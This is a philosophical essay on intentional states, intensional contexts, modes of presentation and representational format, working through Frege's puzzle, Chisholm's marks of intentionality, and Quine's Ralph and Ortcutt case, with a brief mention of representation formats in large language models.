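# Does mental content depend on format? Intensionality, ways of presenting an object, and the representations of AI systems

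## What do "intentional", "intensional" and "format" mean?

Philosophers call a mental state intentional when it is about something. Believing that it is raining, wanting coffee and seeing a piano are all intentional states. A standard example comes from the Superman stories, which philosophers treat as true for this purpose. Lois Lane, a reporter, works with Clark Kent and takes little interest in him. She admires Superman, who rescues people and can fly, but she does not know that he is Clark Kent.

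"Superman" and "Clark Kent" are therefore co-referring terms, meaning that they refer to the same object. Lois believes that Superman is strong. She does not believe that Clark Kent is strong, and she also believes that he isn't. All of these reports seem true, even though her beliefs are about the same man.

Lois is ignorant, but she does not seem irrational. The argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses a principle that Saul Kripke named Disquotation, under which anyone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Lois accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong", so she believes that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not. If the two names were interchangeable in reports of her beliefs, she would also believe that Clark Kent is strong, and so would believe a proposition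 and its negation. Yet she could not find the mistake by thinking harder, because she does not know that Superman and Clark Kent are the same man.

Under a companion principle, someone who on reflection denies a sentence, or withholds assent from it, does not believe what it expresses. Lois denies "Clark Kent is strong". If the names were interchangeable, a person reporting her beliefs would have to say that she both does and does not believe that Clark Kent is strong. The natural way to avoid this contradiction is to deny that the names are interchangeable. Kripke instead suspected that the fault lay in the whole practice of reporting beliefs, so the argument against interchangeability is strong but not a proof.

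### Two tests on sentences

In an extensional, or transparent, context, replacing a term with another that refers to the same thing never changes whether the sentence is true. In an intensional, or opaque, context, it can. The terms come from "extension", the set of things to which an expression applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which have the same extension, because every creature with one has the other, but differ in intension, which is roughly their meaning.

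One test for an extensional context is substitution. The rule of inference behind it has two premises and a conclusion:

- t₁ = t₂
- φ(t₁)
- therefore φ(t₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are terms that refer to something, and φ is the rest of the sentence, which has to stay the same throughout. "Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia" passes because Istanbul is Constantinople, and it follows that Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. "Lois believes that Superman can fly" fails because replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" seems to turn a truth into a falsehood.

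As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* points out, the inference assumes that the two names refer to one man, which they do, but not that Lois knows this. Her ignorance explains why she never tells herself that Clark can fly, but not why the inference fails. Besides, if the rule worked inside reports of her mental states, it would imply that she isn't ignorant. Lois surely realises that Superman is Superman, so replacing the second "Superman" with "Clark Kent" would mean that she realises that Superman is Clark Kent.

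The other test is whether a sentence allows existential generalisation, the inference from "a is F" to "there is something that is F" (in symbols, from Fa to ∃x Fx). "Lois has found an extraterrestrial" passes because it can't be true unless there are extraterrestrials, but "Lois is looking for an extraterrestrial" fails because people can search for things that do not exist.

The two tests do not always agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* describes a thirsty person who thinks that H₂O is a kind of rat poison. He wants water but does not want H₂O, so "wants" fails the substitution test. "Needs" passes it, because he needs H₂O whatever he believes about it. But "needs" still fails the existence test, because a team can need a better coach even when there are none. In Lois's case, the substitution test is the one that matters. She is right that Superman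 exists, but she does not know that she has two names for him.

"Intentional", with a t, describes states that are about something, while "intensional", with an s, describes places in sentences. Neither word means "on purpose" here, although an intention to do something is one kind of intentional state.

The two features often occur together, as they do with Lois, but each can occur without the other. If Jimi Hendrix saw Bob Dylan at Woodstock, then he saw Robert Zimmerman at Woodstock, because Dylan is Zimmerman, whether or not Hendrix had ever heard the name "Zimmerman". In this example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the report is extensional even though seeing Dylan certainly looks like an intentional state. Quotation, by contrast, is intensional without involving anyone's mental state. It is true that "Istanbul" has eight letters, but the claim becomes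 false if we substitute "Constantinople", a name for the same city.

Older writing sometimes uses "intentional" where a present-day author would mostly write "intensional". In *Perceiving*, Chisholm (1957) applied "intentional" to sentences, as part of an attempt to distinguish the mental from the non-mental by the logic of the language that describes it. In his usage, "Diogenes looked for an honest man" is an intentional sentence, and "Diogenes sits in his tub" is not.

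### Object, content and vehicle

Suppose a visitor wants to walk from the station to the library. One friend draws her a map. Another writes directions: leave by the main exit, cross the bridge, turn left at the church. The map and the directions represent the same route.

The route is the object, a stretch of pavement that exists whether or not anyone draws or describes it. The content of a representation is what it conveys about its object, and philosophers usually specify it by the conditions under which the representation would be true or accurate. If the visitor actually has to turn right at the church, both friends have made the same mistake. The vehicle is the physical item that carries the content, which is ink lines for one friend and ink letters for the other.

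In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) count only the physical properties to which an interpreter or a system is sensitive as relevant to the vehicle. For a paper map, these are the printed shapes and colours, not the type of paper. For an electronic computer, they are the voltage ranges that code for 1s and 0s, and the exact voltage within a range doesn't matter. For a brain, the best guess is some aspect of neural activity, such as firing rates.

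Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani add that different vehicles can often carry the same content. They say "often" because they doubt that a photograph of a face has exactly the same content as a verbal description of its features. The same doubt applies to the map and the directions. Both show the same left turn, but the map may also show a bend in the river and several side streets that the directions leave out. The example does not settle whether a more careful pair of friends could produce a map and a set of directions with exactly the same content.

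Philosophers can agree that Lois's beliefs about Superman and Clark Kent differ and still disagree about whether the *contents* of those beliefs differ. "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" attribute the same property to the same man, so plausibly neither could be true without the other. If content is just truth conditions, the two sentences have the same content. Some philosophers also include the thinker's way of thinking of the man in the content. Others leave it out and locate the difference between Lois's two outlooks elsewhere in her mind.

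### Two senses of "format"

To say that thought depends on "format" can mean two quite different things.

It can mean that thought depends on the mode of presentation, which is the way a thinker has an object in mind, not the object itself. The phrase comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who used it in 1892 to explain what he called the sense of an expression. Lois thinks of the same man in two ways, as the hero in the cape and as her colleague in the office. A report or a mental state is presentation-sensitive if it differs when the mode of presentation differs but the object is the same.

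Or it can mean that thought depends on vehicle format, the kind of structure a vehicle has and the operations that structure allows. The visitor's map and her directions differ in format. If a flood closes the bridge, she can work out a detour from the map but not from the directions. If the library moves, the friend can update its distance from every other building by redrawing one square on the map. Someone who had written those distances in sentences would have to correct each one separately.

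The vehicle can change while the format stays the same. If the second friend texts the directions instead of writing them on paper, the vehicle changes from ink to pixels, but the format is still sentence-like.

Maps and directions are only a rough guide to what goes on inside a head or a computer. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani argue in *Frames of Discovery and the Formats of Cognitive Representation* that public representations differ from cognitive ones in many of their central features, so analogies between them can frame the question badly. Their 2023 article gives one reason. A street map works partly because of social conventions and because people can interpret it. A theory of internal representations cannot assume a reader in that way, since internal representations are supposed to help explain how anyone becomes able to read and interpret. The visitor's map therefore illustrates the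 distinction but is not evidence about which formats minds contain.

Mode of presentation and vehicle format can vary independently. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same vehicle format, since both are proper names in the same alphabet and fit into the same slots in sentences, but they present the man differently. Similarly, a photograph of him in the air and one of him at his desk are both pictures, but Lois would think they showed different people.

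The reverse case pairs the photograph of Clark at his desk with the name "Clark Kent". One vehicle format is picture-like and the other is language-like, but Lois associates both with her colleague and neither with the hero. Someone who distinguishes modes of presentation very finely will object that a picture never presents a man in quite the way a name does. That may be so, but the picture and the name don't differ in the way that confuses Lois.

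### Three claims

With the terms in place, the question whether mental content depends on format breaks up into three claims.

1. Reports of mental states are presentation-sensitive. Whether it is true to say "Lois believes that he can fly", with a name in place of "he", can depend on which of the man's names the speaker uses.
2. Mental states themselves are presentation-sensitive. Lois's belief about Superman and her belief about Clark Kent differ as states of Lois, and would differ if nobody ever reported them.
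3. Vehicle format individuates content. To individuate things is to settle when two of them count as the same and when as different, so the claim is that a content could not stay the same if the format of its vehicle changed. Content of that kind is format-dependent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intensional verbs, some philosophers, most notably Nathan Salmon, think substitution only seems to fail in belief reports. On their view, Lois does believe that Clark Kent can fly, even though it sounds odd to say so.

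Even if they are wrong and reports really are sensitive to names, it does not follow that beliefs are sensitive to presentation. A sentence's truth can depend on which name it uses for reasons unrelated to the condition of the thing it describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the logician W. V. Quine's example of a painter with two names, Giorgione and Barbarelli. "Giorgione is so-called because of his size" is true, but it becomes false if "Barbarelli" replaces "Giorgione". The truth value changes because "so" refers to whichever name comes before it, not because of any difference in the painter.

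Belief reports may have a similar hidden mechanism. Goodman and Lederman, in *Perspectivism*, hold that the sentence "Lois knows that Superman flies, but she doesn't know that Clark flies" is true as people ordinarily use it, but that the context shifts halfway through. If they are right, we can explain why both halves of the sentence are true by how the report works, without first settling how Lois's mind is structured. Searle (1983), in *Intensional reports of Intentional states and speech acts*, makes the general point that it is a mistake to infer that intentional states must be intensional because reports of them are, though he allows that some mental states are intensional.

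The evidence for presentation-sensitive states has to come from Lois herself, and her inferences provide some. If someone tells her that Clark Kent is in trouble, she will not infer that the man she loves is in trouble.

But that behaviour is not evidence about vehicle format. Lois might store her beliefs in a sentence-like form with two symbols for the man, one linked to the cape and the other to the office. Her beliefs would then differ in mode of presentation but share a vehicle format. Evidence that content depends on format would have to come from a case where a sentence-like vehicle and a map-like vehicle present the same object in the same way but differ in content, and only the difference in format could explain this.

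Anyone looking for such a case also has to know what the vehicles are, which is far from obvious when the representations aren't on paper. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory asks what the vehicles of representation are in artificial neural networks, computer systems that learn from data, and what format those vehicles have. Mallory argues that neither question has a single answer and allows that one network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. If so, a result about one kind of vehicle may not hold for the others.

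## What did Chisholm's argument show?

Much of *Perceiving*, by the Brown University philosopher Roderick Chisholm, explains perception through the idea of assuming, or accepting, that something is so. Chapter eleven asks what assuming is. In the 1950s many philosophers and psychologists hoped to define words such as "assume" and "believe" in terms of behaviour or bodily states. Chisholm argued that their definitions failed, and he took this as support for the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's claim that mental phenomena are directed at objects in a way that nothing physical is.

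Brentano took a phrase for this from medieval philosophy, "intentional inexistence". The "in" means that the object exists inside the thought, whether or not it exists anywhere else. Diogenes, the Greek philosopher who lived in a tub, could have looked for an honest man even if there had been none, but he could not have sat in a tub that didn't exist. Similarly, a horse can want a meal it will never get, but it can't eat oats that don't exist. William James could believe there were tigers in India even if there were none, but he could not have shot one there.

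Chisholm claims that some psychological phenomena are unlike anything purely physical. He rejects the conclusion that Diogenes stands in a relation to a peculiar sort of man who does not exist, and he notes that Brentano later rejected it too. Chisholm had used the same examples in *Intentionality and Signs*, a paper he read to the American Philosophical Association in December 1951. In "Sentences about Believing" (1955–56), he attacked several proposed definitions of belief.

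### The marks of an intentional sentence

Chisholm restated Brentano's claim about phenomena as a claim about the sentences people use to describe them, which made it easier to test. He called a sentence intentional if it has any of three marks.

One of Chisholm's criteria for intentional sentences concerns existence. A simple declarative sentence is intentional if it contains a name or description and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing named or described exists, or that it doesn't. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" is intentional because you can assert or deny it without committing yourself on whether there are honest men. "Diogenes sits in his tub" doesn't meet this criterion, because it implies that there is a tub.

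The truth mark is the counterpart for sentences that contain a whole clause. Such a sentence is intentional if neither it nor its denial settles whether the clause is true. "James believes there are tigers in India" has this mark, but "He succeeded in visiting India" lacks it because it implies that he visited India. Chisholm also considers "He is able to visit India", which leaves open whether he goes. Its denial implies that he doesn't, so the sentence lacks the mark. The definition includes the denial because otherwise every statement about what someone can do would count as intentional.

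The substitution mark concerns co-referring terms. Let A be a sentence that contains a name or description. Let E be a statement that the object it picks out is identical with the object that some other name or description picks out. Let B be the result of putting the other expression into A. Then A is intentional if A and E together do not imply B. Chisholm's example is about Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied forces in western Europe in 1944 and followed Harry Truman as president of the United States in 1953:

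- A: In 1944, most of us knew that Eisenhower was the one in command.
- E: Eisenhower was the man who was to succeed Truman.
- B: In 1944, most of us knew that the man who was to succeed Truman was the one in command.

In 1944, most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but people did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, since Truman was not yet president. Chisholm needed this third mark because "know" does not meet the other two. Nobody can know that Eisenhower is in command unless he is. The same is true of "see" and "perceive", as Chisholm uses them. A guest at a party can see that John is the man in the corner without seeing that John is ill, even if he is.

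Of the three marks, only substitution shows presentation-sensitivity. Sentences A and B are about the same man and attribute the same knowledge about him. They differ only in how they pick him out. Chisholm remarks that this mark is essentially Frege's idea of indirect reference.

Chisholm adds a rule for compound sentences, which are built from other sentences with connectives such as "and", "if-then" and "because". A compound is intentional if and only if at least one of its parts is. "If Parsifal sought the Holy Grail, he was a Christian" is intentional because "Parsifal sought the Holy Grail" has the existence mark. Several of Chisholm's replies to possible counterexamples depend on this rule.

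### The thesis and its escape clause

With the marks in hand, Chisholm restates Brentano's thesis in two parts.

1. We do not need intentional sentences to describe anything nonpsychological.
2. To describe perceiving, assuming, believing, knowing, wanting, hoping and other such attitudes, we must use either (a) intentional sentences or (b) terms that we do not need when we describe nonpsychological phenomena.

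Chisholm claims in part 1 only that we do not need intentional sentences to describe physical things. He admits that people often use them. For example, someone may say that a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12. This sentence is intentional because, although twelve is also the number of months in a year, nobody would infer that the register knows that 7 and 5 make the number of months in a year. But we can describe the same fact without "knows" by saying that if you press the keys marked "7" and "5", the register will produce a slip marked "12". Chisholm also replaces "This weapon, suitably placed, is capable of causing the destruction of Boston" with "If this weapon were suitably placed, then Boston would be destroyed". He allows one possible exception to part 1, for comparisons such as "Some lizards look like dragons", and says that his argument does not depend on it.

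Part 2(b) prevents a critic from refuting the thesis just by inventing a term. Suppose that a man takes something to be a deer. To avoid the intentional sentence, a critic could say "His perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", which has none of the marks. But physicists, chemists and geologists don't need the term "deer-inclusive", so the sentence falls under (b). The thesis stands until the critic can explain the term in a nonintentional sentence that uses only ordinary physical vocabulary.

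This demand is fair, but it changes the thesis. Under (b), a description of the mind can lack every mark and still count in Chisholm's favour, so long as it contains a word that only psychology needs. The thesis then comes down to the claim that nobody can translate talk of attitudes into nonintentional, purely physical talk. A claim of that kind could be true of any subject whose vocabulary resists translation, so Chisholm's argument depends largely on whether the translations really do fail.

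### Can anyone define belief in other terms?

One of the ways to produce such a translation that Chisholm considers most promising is to define thinking through the use of language. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer had suggested that a man is thinking of a unicorn if, among other things, he is disposed to use symbols that designate unicorns. But "designates" is also an intentional term. "In German, *Einhorn* designates unicorns" has the existence mark, since neither it nor its denial implies that there are unicorns or that there aren't. So Ayer's definition helps only if someone can also define "designates" without using intentional terms.

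Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, had proposed something close to this in 1955. He defined the intension of a predicate for a speaker as the general condition an object must fulfil for the speaker to be willing to ascribe the predicate to it. Chisholm interprets "ascribe" behaviourally, as saying yes when someone uses the predicate to ask about an object that is present. Suppose Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes when someone asks "Hund?" By this definition, the fox fulfils the intension of *Hund*, which is wrong because the word should apply only to dogs.

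Counting only what Karl says more often than not would allow for an occasional slip, but the definition would still fail if he was wrong about the only fox he ever met. He would never have said yes to "Fuchs?" in the presence of a fox, so the fox would not fulfil the intension of his word for foxes. The definition would also fail if Karl believed in unicorns and, the one time he thought he saw one, was looking at a horse. The horse would then fulfil the intension of *Einhorn*. Requiring Karl to *believe* that the object meets the condition gets these cases right, but then the definition of "intension" contains "believe", so no one can use it to define belief. According to Chisholm, Carnap conceded the point and agreed that "designates" should be defined in terms of "believes".

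Psychologists had another idea, the theory of the substitute stimulus. On this theory, a bell is a sign of food to a dog because it affects the dog in a way similar to how food would have. Chisholm asks how similar the effects have to be.

| Requirement on the sign's effects | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It has some of the effects that food would have | Every stimulus is a sign of every other, since all of them cause some neural activity |
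| It has all of the effects that food would have | The dog must start to eat the bell |
| It has effects that only food would have | Only food can be a sign of food |

A more careful version of the definition, by the psychologist Charles Osgood, requires the subject to have met the object before. Chisholm replies that he has never seen the President of the United States, so by that definition no announcement could signify to him that the President was about to arrive.

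The philosopher Hans Reichenbach applied a similar analysis to taking something to be a dog. In his first version, you take something to be a dog if you are in a bodily state that you are in whenever a dog stimulates your senses. But being alive is such a state, so on this version everyone alive takes something to be a dog. In his second version, you must have all the neural properties that, by the laws of nature, anyone stimulated by a dog must have. This avoids that result, but it also implies that you can't be stimulated by a dog without taking it to be one.

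Karl's fox and Reichenbach's dog both raise the difficulty of accounting for mistakes. If a response is about whatever triggers it, no response can be mistaken. Later philosophers named a version of this the disjunction problem, and many have tried to solve it by defining content through causal or evolutionary history. Chisholm's objections don't apply to those theories. He shows that the definitions on offer in the 1950s either fail or rely on the term they were supposed to define, which is good evidence of a difficulty but no proof that a better definition is impossible. He claims no more than that himself, saying that his conclusion holds "until such programs are carried out".

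### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm thinks expectation gives the reductionist the best chance. If I expect a car to stop, I am in a state that the car's stopping would fulfil and its failure to stop would disrupt. So we might define expecting an event as being in a bodily state that only the event would fulfil, or that only its failure to occur would disrupt. "Fulfil" could mean something like reinforcement, and "disrupt" something like surprise or shock. Chisholm grants that this account may even be correct for the dog that hears the bell.

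Chisholm then applies the definition to a person, Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. By the definition, Jones is in a bodily state that meeting her there would fulfil or that failing to meet her would disrupt. But if he meets his aunt and takes her to be someone else, his bodily state is not fulfilled, although what he expected has happened. He could also meet a stranger and take the stranger to be his aunt, which would fulfil his state without what he expected having happened.

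A defender of the definition can add that Jones must perceive that the woman is his aunt, but this reintroduces an intentional term and still isn't enough. Suppose Jones is at the railway station but thinks he is at the bus terminal. If his aunt walks up to him, he will be surprised to see her, even though he recognises her and she is where he expected her to be. So the definition needs a further condition about where he believes he is. And if he is there only briefly and doesn't much care about his aunt, he may be neither satisfied nor frustrated. Adding that he must be *looking for* her puts another intentional term into the definition, and even then a stronger desire may keep him from reacting as predicted.

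Chisholm uses the case to show that the definition is circular, but it also bears on presentation-sensitivity, and more directly than the Eisenhower example does. The Eisenhower example is about which sentences follow from which, so someone could accept it and still suspect that it reveals only a quirk of the verb "know". In the Jones case, the difference shows in how Jones reacts. His aunt walks up to him on the platform in both versions of the story. If he recognises her, he relaxes, and if he doesn't, he goes on checking his watch. His reaction depends on who he takes the woman to be, not on whether or how anyone reports his state of mind.

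The case shows that the aunt's presence is not enough to explain what Jones does, and that a theory of expectation has to include something about how she appears to him. The difference between recognising her and failing to recognise her could still have a physical explanation. Recognising someone presumably involves a change in the brain, and a future neuroscience might describe that change without using the word "takes".

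### Sentences that do not fit the marks

The marks fail in both directions as a test of which sentences are about the mind. Eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets in the solar system. But the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven, since there might have been only six. The statement about eight therefore has the substitution mark, though it isn't about anyone's mind. Statements of chance can have the truth mark. "It is ninety per cent likely that this atom will decay within the hour" implies neither that the atom will decay nor that it won't, and the same is true of its denial.

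Chisholm can answer the atom example by saying that we can give the atom's decay rate instead, in a sentence with none of the marks. That would save part 1 of his thesis, which is about what we *need*, but it would not save the marks as a test for individual sentences. Necessity is harder for him to answer, unless he is prepared to say that a description of the physical world never has to mention it.

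The compound-sentence rule also excludes some sentences that use "because". Mammals can have heart attacks because they are creatures with hearts, not because they are creatures with kidneys, although the two phrases have the same extension. "Because" is on Chisholm's list of connectives, and neither half of the sentence is intentional, so the whole sentence doesn't count as intentional. He excludes the case by stipulation, without explaining why belief differs from "because".

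Martin and Pfeifer (1986), in *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, made the most systematic attack. They argued that recent accounts of intentionality fail to separate it from the dispositions of inorganic objects, such as solubility. They called this a quick road to panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere, and took it as a sign that philosophers needed a better account. One of their examples is an apparatus capable of affecting the clouds so that it will rain tomorrow. Neither the claim that the apparatus has this capability nor its denial implies that it will rain or that it won't. Chisholm excluded "He is able to visit India" because its denial implies that the man doesn't go. That reason doesn't exclude the claim about the apparatus, because it may rain tomorrow even if the apparatus can't cause it.

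Chisholm would presumably treat the machine as he treated the weapon, and say that if someone switched it on, it would rain. By his rule, a conditional with ordinary parts is not intentional. But it's doubtful that conditionals always capture dispositions. C. B. Martin, Pfeifer's coauthor, later imagined a device attached to a dead wire that makes the wire live the instant a conductor touches it. It is true of this wire that current would flow if a conductor touched it, even though the wire is dead.

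The philosopher U. T. Place accepted much of the attack but drew a different conclusion. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, complained that Martin and Pfeifer's examples were contrived and changed from one mark to the next. He replaced them with a single pair, "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "The pane of glass is liable to break", and tested both against five marks of intentionality from the literature. The glass may never break, just as Joe may never eat the apple. We have to describe the glass's brittleness in terms of breaking, just as we have to describe Joe's desire in terms of eating. And just as Joe need not want an apple of any particular size, the glass is not liable to break into any particular number of pieces. Place concluded that Brentano had found the mark of dispositions in general, which mental states have because they are dispositions.

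The glass, however, does not pass the substitution test. Joe may want to eat the red apple on the left but not the apple that Jane picked, even though they are the same apple. Place reports that he tried to build a comparable example for the glass and failed every time.

Martin and Pfeifer thought they had an example. An acid can turn a piece of litmus paper into the only pink object at a certain place. The only pink object there is also the only object there with a certain mass. But it doesn't follow that the acid can turn the paper into the only object there with that mass. Place replied that no term can refer to a disposition in the way that a name refers to a person. I don't think this answers the example, because the terms being swapped refer to the paper. A better reply is that the example depends on descriptions. If we gave the paper two proper names, the acid could do the same things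 to it whichever name we used. The necessity case is similar. On Kripke's widely accepted view, a proper name picks out the same object in every possible situation, so swapping one name for another cannot change what is necessary.

Belief, by contrast, is sensitive even to swapping one name for another. If Kripke is right, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" pick out the same man in every possible situation, yet swapping them still seems able to turn a true report of what Lois believes into a false one. Philosophers call contexts that draw distinctions this fine hyperintensional. A stricter version of the substitution mark, limited to proper names, would therefore exclude the acid and the number of planets but still include Lois's beliefs.

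It would not exclude quotation, though, and Place thinks that opacity signals quotation. If Philip said that Tully denounced Catiline, a reporter who writes that Philip said that *Cicero* denounced Catiline may misrepresent him, even though Tully was Cicero. On Place's view, a report of what Philip believes is likewise an indirect quotation of what he would say if asked. His best evidence is an example he adapts from Donald Davidson. Suppose Joe is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man. If Joe is a person, we can't conclude that he is pleased that the Bishop has returned, because he may not know that Victor is the Bishop. We can conclude this if Joe is a dog, and Place infers that the report about the dog involves no quotation, because there is nothing the dog would say.

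That seems right about the report, but Joe the dog can still make Jones's mistake. If Victor comes home in a motorcycle helmet, Joe may growl at the man he has been waiting for all day. Joe's behavior depends on how he takes Victor, even if every report of his attitudes is transparent. Place's theory may well explain why substitution fails in many sentences, but it does not resolve the aunt case.

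Mental descriptions that lack the marks are easier to find. Place points out that "watch", "look at" and "listen to" describe mental activities and have none of the marks. If you are watching Clark Kent, you are watching Superman. "Jones is in pain" contains no clause and mentions no object, so it has none of them either. Chisholm could reasonably reply that his thesis covers only attitudes such as believing and wanting, not pain, but then the marks don't identify the mental as such.

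### Which comes first, thought or language?

When Chisholm rejected Ayer's definition, he relied on the view that words are noises and marks, which designate things only because people use them to express what they believe or want to convey. Chisholm (1984) made this a principle in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, where he held that any explanation of reference should explain language in terms of thought. The German word *Pferd*, for example, refers to horses insofar as people use it to express thoughts about horses.

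The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars disagreed with Chisholm, and the two published their letters on the subject in 1958. Tsuchiya observes in *Meaning and Intentionality* that both rejected the attempt to reduce talk of thinking to talk of behaviour. They disagreed about whether the notion of meaningful speech explains the notion of thought, or the reverse. Sellars held that we first understand what it is for speech to mean something, and then form the concept of a thought by modelling inner episodes on speech. Chisholm replied, in a line Rosenthal quotes, that "thoughts would be intentional even if there were no linguistic entities", whereas nothing else would be intentional if thoughts were not.

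Rosenthal sides with Chisholm, on the grounds that every meaningful speech act expresses a thought and that people often think without speaking. But Sellars could accept both points, and he agreed that thoughts cause meaningful speech. His claim was about the order in which we come to understand thought and meaningful speech. Infants and animals could have had thoughts long before anyone had the concept of a thought, so Chisholm's remark doesn't refute Sellars's claim. By 1984 Chisholm was proposing to settle the dispute by asking which approach yields the simpler set of concepts, and he admitted that this would take a lot of work.

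According to *Chisholm on Intentionality* (1982), a dissertation on his work, Chisholm held throughout his writings that intentionality separates the mental from the physical. But his account of belief changed. By 1984 he no longer thought of believing as primarily a relation between a person and a proposition. He now held that to believe something is, fundamentally, to attribute a property to oneself. Suppose that exactly one person lives across the street from Ann. If Ann attributes to herself the property of living across the street from someone who is married, she thereby attributes being married to her neighbour. Chisholm calls the first attribution direct and the second indirect.

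The distinction lets him describe a case much like that of Jones and his aunt. Several doctors are wired to diagnostic instruments, and their readings appear on a screen without names. One doctor points to a profile and says, "That person has the disorder." The profile is his own. He has attributed the disorder to himself, but only indirectly, so he doesn't believe that he himself is ill.

This account counts some reports of belief as transparent. If Ann indirectly attributes a property to her neighbour, then she attributes it to that man, whatever we call him. Chisholm accepts that if you correctly believe that one man in California is richer than all the others there, you believe *of* that man that he is the richest man in California, a consequence many people find odd. By the same reasoning, people in 1944 did believe, of the man who was to succeed Truman, that he was in command. So Chisholm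 came to allow a reading of the Eisenhower sentence on which the swap is valid. Two ways of thinking of one man still differ, but now in the relation through which the believer picks him out, such as his living across the street or appearing on a screen.

### Quine's opposite conclusion

W. V. Quine agreed with Chisholm that nobody can define intentional terms in nonintentional ones. In *Word and Object* (1960), he wrote that one can conclude either that intentional terms are indispensable and the mind needs a science of its own, or that the terms are baseless and there is no such science. Quine chose the second. He wanted to leave talk of beliefs out of any description of the true and ultimate structure of reality, though he thought it was practically indispensable in daily life.

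Both reactions are consistent with every argument in chapter eleven. A failed translation shows that two vocabularies don't match, but we need a further argument to show which of them is at fault. For instance, someone might argue that because we predict people so well by asking what they believe, the vocabulary of belief is probably picking out something real. This argument from the usefulness of psychology does not rely on Chisholm's three marks.

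Chisholm's marks are best treated as a fallible sign that a sentence is about the mind. When swapping two names for one person changes whether a sentence is true, the sentence is often about what somebody thinks, but it may be about what somebody said. Many sentences about the mind are also unaffected by the swap. The aunt case is firmer evidence about minds themselves, because it depends on what Jones does.

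Neither gives any evidence about vehicle format. Jones might recognise his aunt by comparing her with something like a remembered picture or a list of features, such as "tall, green hat, walks with a stick". If she arrives without the hat and the stick, either method might fail him, and the definition of expectation breaks down in the same way whichever he uses. In 1984 Chisholm went further and set out to explain belief without any appeal to an "inner language" or "inner systems of representation", so his account has no vehicle whose format we could ask about.

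## Is it the report or the mental state that is sensitive to presentation?

A sceptic can accept that swapping two names for the same person may change whether a belief report is true, but argue that this is only a fact about the grammar of the report. "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is an English sentence, usually spoken by someone other than Lois. Her belief isn't a spoken sentence, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for a belief to be opaque.

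The philosopher John Searle makes this point in *Intensional reports of Intentional states and speech acts*. He separates three questions: what features intentional states have, how ordinary speech represents those features, and how best to represent them in a formal system such as the predicate calculus. He thinks philosophers who try to explain intentionality by analysing intensionality confuse the first question with the second.

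On Searle's account, reports of beliefs are opaque because they represent other representations. Lois's belief that Superman is strong represents a man, and it is true if he is strong, whatever name we use for him. A sentence about her belief represents the belief, so it can be true even if the man is weak, and it can become false if we change how she represents him. Suppose someone copies a tourist's map but replaces every street's nickname with its official name. The new map is just as accurate about the city, but it is not an accurate copy of the tourist's map.

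The belief itself passes the tests for extensional contexts, although the report of it does not. The belief can be true only if the man exists, and replacing its representation of him with another representation of the same man would not change whether it is true.

Searle is right about this, but his point isn't enough for the sceptic, because a mental state can be sensitive to presentation without being intensional. The written sentences "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" are both extensional, but they are still different sentences. Likewise, how Lois thinks of the man could affect which belief she has without affecting whether it is true.

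### Ralph and Ortcutt

Some belief reports let names swap freely, which might suggest that the beliefs they report involve no mode of presentation. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, gave the standard case. He began with the ambiguity of "I want a sloop". The speaker may have a particular boat in mind, or may want only "relief from slooplessness". "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" is ambiguous in the same way:

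- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)
- Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

The upper line means that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, while the lower one means only that Ralph believes there are spies, as most of us do. Quine called these the relational and notional readings. Philosophers now usually call them *de re*, "about the thing", and *de dicto*, "about what is said". A *de re* report relates a thinker to an object and stays true whatever we call the object. A *de dicto* report relates the thinker to the whole claim in the "that"-clause, so calling an object something else can make the report false.

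In Quine's story, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he suspects that the man is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe that Ortcutt is a spy?

If we say that Ralph believes Bernard J. Ortcutt is a spy, we attribute to him a belief he sincerely denies. We could instead say that Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man at the beach is, though both descriptions pick out Ortcutt. But Quine argues that the descriptions in these reports do not refer to anyone, because they follow "believes that". Neither report would then relate Ralph to an actual man, and we could no longer say that there is someone whom Ralph suspects.

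Quine's remedy is to distinguish two uses of "believes". The two-place use relates Ralph to a proposition. The three-place use relates Ralph, a property and a man, as in "Ralph believes being a spy of Ortcutt". This three-place report stays true whichever name we use for Ortcutt. It is also true that Ralph believes *not* being a spy of Ortcutt. Quine does not conclude that Ralph contradicts himself, because he refuses to infer from the two reports that Ralph believes being-a-spy-and-not-a-spy of Ortcutt.

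In 1956 Quine thought that we could generally move from the two-place report to the three-place one. Critics later pointed out that this is too permissive. If no two spies are the same height, Ralph can work out by reasoning alone that the shortest spy is a spy. By Quine's rule, there would be someone he believes to be a spy, although he has no idea who it is. Most people would say that Ralph needs a better connection to the man than a description that happens to fit him.

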